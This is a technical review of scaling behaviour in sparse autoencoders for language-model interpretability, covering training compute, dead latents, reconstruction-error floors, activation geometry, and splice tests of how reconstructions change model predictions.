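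The curve also depends on details of the training code. Batch size substantially changed the error reached with a given amount of compute, but made little difference to the error at convergence if the other settings suited the batch size. The same was true of gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. A different optimiser could therefore shift L(C) even if the subject model stayed the same.

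### The price of convergence

Training to convergence avoids some of these problems but takes more compute as the width n grows. On GPT-4 activations, tokens grow as about n^0.65, so compute grows as about n^1.65. Doubling the width therefore multiplies compute by about 3.1, and a tenfold widening multiplies it by about 45.

Under the joint law at k = 32, halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many latents, or roughly 1,100 times the compute. The figure for the compute-optimal curve is 3,800 times, but that is for halving a larger reducible error, because the curve has a lower error floor than the joint law.

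The exponent of 0.65 is rough. In one of OpenAI's sweeps, the same dictionary needed from 2.0 to 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate. The best learning rate for training to convergence was also about a quarter of the best one for a fixed budget, so settings tuned for one work poorly for the other. In practice, Gao and colleagues would choose a token budget between the two extremes.

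The token trend must also break eventually, since it leaves each latent with fewer and fewer useful examples. Keeping that number constant would require tokens to grow in proportion to width. Compute would then grow as n², and doubling the width would cost four times as much. (Gao and colleagues allow for a token exponent very slightly below 1, because with their initialisation an infinitely wide dictionary is already optimal before training.)

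Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of distinct activations a dictionary needs grows roughly in proportion to its width. They fixed the training budget at 1.28 billion tokens and varied how many were fresh and how many were repeats. Dictionaries of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents came within 0.005 of their best error with 20, 40, 80 and 160 million distinct activations, respectively. The tested amounts were a factor of two apart, so the pattern is only approximately linear. Repetition also stops helping sooner in wider dictionaries. In the fitted law, further passes add little after about 24 repeats for the narrowest dictionary and about 8 for the widest.

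These results don't contradict OpenAI's exponent, which is based on all the tokens an SAE trains on, including repeats. Reusing activations reduces the compute needed to run the subject model but doesn't change the SAE's own training compute.

In the same experiments, extra width lowered the error more when the autoencoders were trained on more tokens. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents lowered it by 0.034 with 128 million tokens and by 0.067 with ten times as many.

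### Dead latents as wasted compute

A dead latent takes as much encoder compute as a live one. Templeton and colleagues found that the share of dead latents rose steeply with width in autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Width | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of its encoder computation went to latents that contributed nothing. Width is also a misleading variable for a scaling law, because the number of live latents grows more slowly than width.

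There was little sign in results on small models that dead latents would become a problem. When Anthropic published the underlying recipe in April 2024, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, and the team saw no need for techniques to revive them.

OpenAI kept the share of dead latents to 7% at 16 million latents by using matched initialisation and an auxiliary loss. With matched initialisation, each latent starts out responding to activations along some direction and adding that same direction to the reconstruction, so its early contributions tend to reduce the error. If the two directions were unrelated, an active latent would mostly add noise and training would tend to make it inactive, which is probably why matched initialisation helps.

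The auxiliary loss measures how well dead latents can reconstruct the leftover error, x − x̂, using only those with the largest encoder outputs, typically 512 of them. The squared error of this second reconstruction is multiplied by about 1/32 and added to the main loss. Its gradient trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, until some have outputs large enough to enter the top k. Because the calculation reuses the encoder pass, it adds only about 10% to the compute.

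Later experiments confirm how much the auxiliary loss matters. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested ordinary SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model. Without the loss, 61% to 83% of latents were dead after 50 million tokens, whereas the standard recipe with the loss left almost none. The paper's alternative, which scores latents by cosine similarity, reduced the dead share to 28% to 72% without the auxiliary loss, so it does not replace the loss.

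More latents die when fewer are allowed to be active at once. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. Without the auxiliary loss, 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. Adding the loss at k = 64 reduced the share to 0.4%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations with known features for *SynthSAEBench* (2026). They found that even with the auxiliary loss, dead latents increased in very sparse dictionaries, at about 15 active latents per sample. The increase was largest in Matryoshka dictionaries. Most of these latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution. A low share of dead latents is therefore necessary for an efficient dictionary, but it doesn't show that the live latents are useful.

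Anthropic described a different approach to training JumpReLU dictionaries in January 2025. It adds a small penalty to every latent whose output is below its threshold, so even a latent that never fires gets a gradient that pushes it towards activating. It also sets the starting offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation at any width, and a sparsity penalty that increases throughout training then reduces that number. The researchers credit both changes with reducing dead latents, but they had not tested every choice separately and did not report the share of dead latents at large widths.

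### Cheaper steps and fewer tokens

Once most latents are alive, the dense encoder pass is the largest remaining use of compute in training the SAE. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this compute by dividing the dictionary into smaller "expert" SAEs. A small router chooses one expert for each activation, so with 64 experts the encoder uses about 1/64 of the usual compute.

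On GPT-2 small, with k = 32, these Switch SAEs often matched the error of TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the training compute. Under OpenAI's law for GPT-4, ten times as much compute lowers reducible error by 18%. However, a Switch SAE is less accurate than an ordinary dictionary of equal width, because related activations can go to different experts, and each expert must then learn its own copy of the same latent. Mudide and colleagues found near-duplicates for 5 to 10% of the learned directions, compared with none in the TopK dictionaries. The accuracy gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. The method worked less well on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream.

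Each expert still has its own dense encoder. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by building the encoder from smaller factors instead of one full n × d matrix.

Another way to reduce training compute is to learn more from each token. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trace part of the data requirement to rare features. Under ordinary gradient descent, a direction that is active on few tokens receives little total correction, so the autoencoder learns it slowly. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates using the statistics of the latents. They prove that a rescaling of this kind gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. If this carries over to large dictionaries, part of the growth in tokens needed for convergence may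 come from the optimiser rather than a need for more data.

They tested BeFOND at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 524,000 latents. After roughly 6 million tokens, it matched the sparse-probing scores of Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 8 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The reduction in compute must be smaller, because BeFOND has no encoder and refines its latent values over repeated steps for each activation, while an ordinary SAE computes them in one pass. The comparison is of probing scores, so it does not show that BeFOND reaches the same reconstruction error with a thousandth of the data.

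## Why does reconstruction error level off?

Gao and colleagues had to include an error floor to fit their results well, even though an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token would have no error.

These two facts are compatible because a perfect dictionary would be impossibly wide. With a single active latent, the decoder needs a direction close to every possible activation. In a space of 768 dimensions, halving the gaps between neighbouring directions takes 2^767, or about 10^231, times as many directions. The limiting case is therefore a poor guide to the widths anyone can train, and a fitted floor may simply be error that falls too slowly to notice. Possible causes of this slow decline include noise in the activations, mistakes made by the autoencoder, and curved features that a few straight directions fit badly.

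### Unstructured content

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly with width. At the extreme, part of each activation could be pure noise. To measure how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained some with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors of 768 entries, the length of GPT-2 small's activations. The width exponent was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations. At an exponent of 0.04, ten times as many latents remove only 9% of the error, and halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many.

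A mixture of structured content and noise would produce a bend like the one in the fits. If each contributed 0.20 to a dictionary's error, widening the dictionary a thousandfold would reduce the structured part to about 0.03 but the noise only to 0.15. Noise would then make up more than four fifths of the error, and the curve would look almost flat.

The experiment shows that noise could cause the bend, but not that language models' activations contain much noise. Any other content that SAEs learn slowly would have the same effect.

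### The "dark matter" of SAEs

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the reconstruction error into linear and nonlinear parts. For each dictionary, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x. The map's prediction is the linear part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part.

Splitting the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't helps distinguish two kinds of failure. When a dictionary has no latent for some direction, its error there is the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute. When the encoder activates the wrong latent or gives it the wrong value, the error depends on which latents crossed their thresholds, so no single linear map can compute it.

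Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations for each dictionary and tested the linear map on held-out activations. Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. It predicted less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed sparsity, so nearly all the improvement came from the linear part. On a sample of individual tokens from layer 20, the linear part again shrank while the nonlinear part changed little. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part. At four other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width, although Gemma Scope has too few dictionaries there to establish the trend. The result from the two middle layers may therefore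 not hold throughout a model.

For layer 20, Engels and colleagues extrapolated both trends, using a power law with a floor for the total error and a horizontal line for the nonlinear part. The floor lay above the line, which implies that some linearly predictable error would remain even in a very wide dictionary. They explain this by dividing the error into three sources:

error = missing features + dense content + introduced error

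Missing features are those the dictionary has no latent for yet. Dense content is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot express, such as noise. Introduced error comes from the SAE's imperfect versions of features it has already learned. Only the first source shrinks as the dictionary widens. On this account, the linear part of the error is mostly missing features and dense content, and the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

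To check this interpretation, they needed activations with known contents, so they fed one dictionary's reconstructions back through the same dictionary. They masked latents to imitate missing features and added noise to imitate the other two sources. The estimated dense content correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the inputs, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the outputs. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without noise. Its estimates therefore depend on activations having roughly the structure that SAEs already find in them, which is hard to verify for the part SAEs have missed.

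The properties of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ only modestly. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one dictionary's error. These SAEs left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained. Latents trained on the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

A better encoder hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error either. The researchers kept the learned directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best active latents on each activation, which cut total error by 3% to 5%. The more likely causes of the nonlinear part are the learned directions themselves or too few active latents.

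The amount and type of leftover error also depend on the training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same split to dictionaries trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. They left less error than Gemma Scope's general dictionaries, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of learnable features that a general dictionary had no room for.

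The training objective can also cause a dictionary to leave out a feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty stably ignores a feature. If the feature varies widely while the existing latents are off, making a latent respond to it increases the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so this mechanism cannot explain the error floor in OpenAI's results.

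### Features that absorb latents

Another possibility is that added latents subdivide curved features the dictionary has already found. The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues shows when this becomes a serious problem.

Let p_i be the frequency of the i-th most common feature, which falls as i^−(1+α), and let n_i be the number of the dictionary's N latents assigned to it. If the loss on each feature falls as n_i^(−β), the total to minimise is

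Σ p_i · n_i^(−β), with Σ n_i = N

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the total, so one more latent must bring the same gain everywhere. That gain is proportional to p_i · n_i^(−β−1). Setting it equal for all features gives

n_i ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1. The allocation then has a long tail, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.

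If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary of a million latents would use about a third of them on the single most common feature and find only about 7,500 features in all. A dictionary ten times as wide would find about five times as many features, but its loss would be only 11% lower, because the loss falls as N^(−0.05). A plot of that loss would look much like the plot for Gaussian noise, even though the activations were perfectly structured.

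The value β = 0.05 comes from experiments on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries on points on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the loss (including the L1 penalty) fell at about this rate between 100 and 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, about two latents per dimension were enough, one in each direction along every axis. They think this is probably the best argument against serious waste of latents, because features in language models seem to vary in strength.

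Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the firing rate of the i-th most active latent fell roughly as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74), and they took this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, however, frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, but the model requires a positive α. Firing rates may also be a poor guide to feature frequencies, because one feature can have many latents.

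A more direct check is to look for crowded latents. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional feature, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. This is evidence against extreme crowding at that layer, but it doesn't rule out milder crowding.

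In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) later found a milder form of this. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts with a continuous or cyclic order, such as years, temperatures and days of the week. They measured how much of each concept's variation the dictionary could reconstruct with a limited number of latents. The best possible dictionary would need only about as many latents as the concept has dimensions, but in the trained ones reconstruction kept improving well past that number. For years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others tracked the decade.

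Real dictionaries use extra latents for curved concepts, and many of these latents are partly redundant. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of only two widths, 8 and 16 times the length of the activation vector, and did not measure how the number of extra latents grows with width. Their results therefore don't settle whether these extra latents cause wide dictionaries to miss rare features.

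Latents can also crowd around a feature that isn't curved. In a case study by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. They also caution that an apparent circle can arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so it isn't always clear that a curved shape is one feature.

### Curvature and dimension across layers

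Zaher and colleagues looked instead at the overall shape of the activations at each layer. They tested whether intrinsic dimension and curvature could predict the width exponents they had fitted at the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and they estimated it from the distances between nearest neighbours. They measured curvature by fitting a flat surface to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and then to its 200 nearest, since a flat fit to a curved surface gets worse as the neighbourhood grows.

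At 50 active latents, layers with greater curvature or higher intrinsic dimension had lower exponents. Curvature alone accounted for nearly all the variation in exponents between layers, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.979 on the 2B model and 0.929 on the 9B model. Intrinsic dimension alone had an R² of 0.880 on the 2B model and 0.812 on the 9B model.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because almost any smooth function of depth also fits the exponents. Zaher and colleagues therefore tried to predict the exponents in blocks of consecutive layers after excluding each block and the layers next to it from the fit. Here they used the slope between the two widths that layers share and measured errors on Wikipedia text, so the fitted values differ slightly from those above.

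| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out layers | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry clearly does better than a depth curve on held-out layers, but the test gives it an advantage, because the depth curve has to extrapolate across the missing block while the geometric model gets a fresh measurement at every layer inside it. When Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth depth trend in another test, geometry could not predict what was left. A relationship fitted on one model did transfer well to the other, with an R² of 0.92 from 2B to 9B and 0.97 in reverse for curvature alone, though both models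 belong to the same family.

Curvature may predict the floor more than the rate of improvement, because when error has a floor, a fit that leaves it out gives a lower exponent. In the 2B model, three layers had enough widths to fit a floor, and the exponent of their reducible error was almost the same, at 0.38 to 0.40. Without a floor in the fit, the exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, so nearly all the difference between those layers came from their floors.

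This also undercuts one apparent agreement with OpenAI, whose law gives GPT-4 an exponent of 0.18 five sixths of the way through the model, based on a fit with a floor. The Gemma exponents at the same relative depth are within about 0.03 of that, but they come from fits without a floor. With a floor, the exponents at the three 2B layers are about twice as high.

### Separating curvature from dimension

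Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two independently. The surfaces had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and lay in a 128-dimensional space. Thirteen were exactly flat. For each surface, they trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total, using the same stopping rule at every width.

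| Predictor | R² for the rate of improvement | R² for the error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the widest dictionary. The flat surfaces had almost no error.

The regressions cover the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 active latents are enough to follow the bending of surfaces with fewer dimensions. A surface with d dimensions has d flat directions and can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 others, for a total of 27 when d = 6 and 35 when d = 7. The Gemma layers with fitted floors have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26, so 50 active latents are far too few to cover every possible bend.

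A rough calculation suggests why the two properties act differently. Suppose a dictionary covers a smooth d-dimensional surface with flat patches. With n latents, the width of a patch shrinks as n^(−1/d). The gap between a flat patch and the surface is proportional to the curvature times the square of the patch width, so the squared error is proportional to

curvature² · n^(−4/d)

The dimension d appears in the exponent, whereas curvature only multiplies the result. With d = 20, the exponent would be 0.2, but this number means little because real activations probably combine many features and don't form one smooth surface. The same reasoning fits OpenAI's noise experiment. Gaussian noise is flat but has as many dimensions as the space allows, so its exponent is very low.

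The formula has no error floor, however. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature leaves some error at a fixed sparsity even with infinitely many latents. This conflicts with the perfect dictionary described at the start of this section, because the patches and the gap both become arbitrarily small as latents fill the surface. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe a residual that added width reduces "only slowly over the widths we can train".

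### A floor or a very slow decline?

The existing measurements cannot tell these apart. To see why, compare OpenAI's law for GPT-4 at k = 32, which has a floor of 0.20, with an invented law that has none:

error = 0.349·x^(−0.04) + 0.159·x^(−0.231)

Here x is the width divided by 16,384, and the first exponent is the one OpenAI measured on Gaussian noise.

| Width | OpenAI's law, floor of 0.20 | Invented law, no floor |
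|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 8.4 million | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 67 million | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 275 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The laws agree to two decimal places up to 8 million latents. At 67 million, twice the width of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, they differ by only about 2%. Uncertainty from learning rates and unfinished training could easily hide a difference that small.

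The Gemma Scope data are an even weaker test, because Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six of the 68 layers, three in each of two models. Within each model, the fitted floors rise in the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension. This match would occur by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The widest dictionaries were also trained only briefly, and undertraining can look exactly like a floor. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues also removed points that no scaling law of this kind could produce, such as errors that rose with width. They dropped 19 of 212 points, mostly from the two largest widths, which matter most for estimating a floor.

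They compared the law with a floor against three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws with no floor. A standard criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises extra constants favoured the floor at five of the six layers. But a sum of two power laws needs more constants, so the criterion ranks it lower whenever both curves fit about equally well, as they do in the table above.

A decisive test would need dictionaries trained to convergence over a much greater range of widths. According to OpenAI's trend for GPT-4, training 67 million latents to convergence would take about 30,000 times as much compute as training 131,072, and the predictions of the two laws in the table would still differ by only 2%.

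## Does lower error preserve the model's behaviour?

Even very wide dictionaries leave part of every activation unreconstructed. How much this matters depends on how the subject model uses the missing part. Researchers test this by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and measuring how the model's predictions change. Wider dictionaries degrade the predictions less, but the remaining degradation can look trivial or severe depending on the scale used to measure it, and there are easy ways to reduce it without improving the latents.

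### The splice test

The experimenter runs the subject model up to the dictionary's layer, replaces each token's activation vector with its reconstruction, and lets the later layers run as usual. The experimenter then uses two numbers to compare the spliced model with the original.

The first is the added loss. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The added loss is the increase in this average after the splice, in units called nats. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

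KL = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model, which runs on the autoencoder's reconstructions, gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the added loss is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.04. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL divergence because it also measures changes among the other tokens. One reader replied that these changes may just be noise that nobody needs to explain.

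If text followed the original model's own probabilities, the average added loss would equal the KL divergence, so the two usually move together. This relationship can fail on text the model was never trained to predict. When Lieberum and colleagues spliced dictionaries into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the loss on users' prompts sometimes fell. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches the model to write replies rather than predict what users type. KL divergence would still be positive in such cases, because it is above zero whenever the model's predictions differ from the original's.

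### Why equal errors can do unequal harm

For a small reconstruction error e = x̂ − x, a standard approximation is

KL ≈ ½·eᵀGe

where the matrix G describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to each direction. The squared error is eᵀe, which gives every direction the same weight. Zaher and colleagues describe this mismatch as a limitation of ordinary SAE training, although they did not compute G for real models.

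Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01. An error of (0.1, 0.7) has a squared length of 0.50 and a KL divergence of about 0.007. An error of (0.5, 0) has half the squared length, 0.25, but about 17 times the KL divergence, 0.125. *FACE* (2025), a method that learns dictionaries of concepts for classifiers, adds a KL term to its training loss because low reconstruction error alone does not guarantee matching predictions.

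Under the formula, KL divergence should fall in proportion to squared error if a wider dictionary shrinks the error without changing its mix of directions. It should fall more slowly if the extra latents mostly remove error that has little effect on the model's output.

### How closely behaviour follows error

Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents at 128, varied only the width, and found that both KL divergence and added loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. They were most confident of this on GPT-2 small, but their GPT-4 runs were consistent with it. When only the width varies, then, reconstruction error is a good guide to how well a dictionary preserves the model's behaviour, and if the error levels off, the added loss should too.

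The relationship between reconstruction error and the model's loss depends on the training method. At the same reconstruction error, TopK dictionaries added less loss than dictionaries with other activation functions. The relationship also no longer holds if the experimenter changes k after training. Activating many more latents than in training makes reconstruction substantially worse but has a milder effect on the loss.

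The effect of a given reconstruction error also depends on where in the network the dictionary is applied. In Gemma Scope, dictionaries for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs had roughly comparable reconstruction errors, but those for the residual stream consistently increased the model's loss more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers pass on, whereas a single sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

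Consistent with OpenAI's result, Gemma Scope found that wider dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B added less loss at a given sparsity. Its dictionaries added the least loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on multilingual records of the European Parliament, possibly because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

### 98% of the loss, or 10% of the compute

A raw added loss is hard to interpret, so many papers report the fraction of loss recovered:

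loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero. Against this baseline, OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4. However, zeroing the residual stream destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Gao and colleagues prefer to report how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the spliced model's loss. For the same dictionary, this was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

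Both figures can be true because language models improve slowly with compute. The table shows a hypothetical model with a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 12 nats when the activation is set to zero. For this model, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by 0.18 nats.

| Loss recovered | Added loss | Equivalent pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 98.2% | 0.18 | 10% |
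| 99% | 0.10 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 88% |

Compute-equivalent loss is the more informative scale, because the differences in loss that matter between language models are small compared with the increase from deleting a layer's activation. But it is still an average over all tokens, so GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstructions spliced in may have different abilities from a smaller model with the same loss.

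Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced a Gemma Scope dictionary into Gemma 2 models and tested them on the benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Subject model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced |
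|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The 2B model lost about a fifth of its above-chance MMLU score. The 27B model lost little on MMLU but more than the 9B model on HellaSwag, so one benchmark is not enough to judge the damage. The table also does not isolate the effect of model size, because Gemma Scope's only dictionaries for the 27B model have 131,072 latents.

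Errors also compound when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once, as researchers would like to do when tracing a computation through the network. Llama-3.1 8B had a total loss of 3.55 nats with dictionaries of 131,072 latents at three layers. The loss rose to almost 10 nats with dictionaries at five layers, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

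### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Gurnee tested dictionaries of about 25,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, by comparing each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, replacing the activations with the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as replacing them with the random vectors, depending on the layer. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

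Shrinkage did not cause the gap, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length, while keeping its direction, had almost no effect on the predictions. The gap also wasn't just a build-up of related errors across tokens, because it remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, but others were far worse.

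Gurnee's concern was that lowering reconstruction error might not make dictionaries more faithful to the model. But he also suggested a less worrying explanation for his results, that random directions are too weak a baseline. If activations vary in only some dimensions and the model is largely insensitive to the rest, much of a random perturbation has little effect. Under the approximation above, a model that responded equally to 22% to 45% of its dimensions, and not at all to the others, would produce Gurnee's ratios if all the SAE error fell in the dimensions it responded to.

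One reader argued that the result could count in favour of SAEs. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading only slightly, and the model may filter out these small changes. An error along real feature directions would be more disruptive. Gurnee thought the harm varied too much between tokens for this to explain all of it.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reproduced the gap and then tried fairer comparisons. One used the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text as the perturbation. Another used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so the perturbation mostly followed directions in which activations vary. These perturbations did roughly as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close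 at layer 6 for dictionaries with various numbers of active latents, but differences remained at other layers.

This correction explains most of what was puzzling about SAE errors, but the errors still damage the model's behaviour. They lie largely in directions the model uses, so they do more harm than their length alone would suggest. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) likewise found GPT-2 more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than to movement in a random direction. That comparison is less controlled, because moving towards another activation also removes part of the original one, which Lee and Heimersheim found increases the effect.

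Neither Gurnee nor Lee and Heimersheim varied width systematically, so their results do not show whether errors of a given size become more or less harmful as dictionaries grow. Repeating the comparison at several widths with sparsity held fixed would help test this.

### Training on the model's outputs

A dictionary can be trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the squared error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and those of the model with the dictionary spliced in. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the added loss to less than 45% of that from an ordinary dictionary with the same sparsity.

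The resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations much worse at every later layer, which suggests that the spliced model reached similar predictions through different computations. A second version therefore also penalised squared error at the later layers. This brought the activations at those layers close to those of an ordinary splice while keeping most of the benefit. The table compares three dictionaries with similar added loss.

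| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later-layer error | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Braun and colleagues also widened the ordinary dictionary from 46,080 latents to 76,800, but this did not noticeably change its trade-off between sparsity and added loss. But the increase was small. At the width exponent of 0.26 that OpenAI found for GPT-2 small, it would remove only about 12% of the reducible error, even if all the new latents were alive.

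Later work achieved similar gains with much less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained dictionaries on squared error and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the added loss. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, this method matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but did worse at 20. A very small, rank-2 correction to the dictionary's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the damage seems to come from a simple, easily fixed error.

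Chen and colleagues adjusted the subject model rather than the dictionary. They trained small additions to the model's weights so that its predictions with the dictionary spliced in matched the original model's. After 15 million tokens, this had closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss for Gemma Scope dictionaries. Adjusting only the first layer after the dictionary achieved 88% of the reduction from adjusting all the later layers.

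For comparison, OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 at k = 32 implies that cutting the total error of a 131,072-latent dictionary by 30% would take more than a hundred times as many latents. If added loss fell in proportion to error, a brief adjustment of the model would reduce added loss as much as that widening, without changing any latents. A fall in added loss is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found better features.

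Good average predictions can also hide damage to particular abilities. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a training method meant to preserve what simple decoders can read from activations. In all three pairs of GPT-2 dictionaries, the new method did no worse than squared-error training on KL divergence over ordinary web text. But the spliced model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate than with squared-error training at choosing the correct name to complete a sentence.

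### Preserved behaviour with unreadable latents

The splice test does not measure whether latents are interpretable. Consider a dictionary for GPT-2 small with two latents for each of the 768 entries in the activation vector, one that copies positive values and one that copies negative values. Its 1,536 latents reproduce every activation perfectly, so the added loss is zero, but they are as hard to interpret as the original entries. Requiring sparsity rules out this dictionary but does not ensure that the latents of a sparse dictionary are interpretable.

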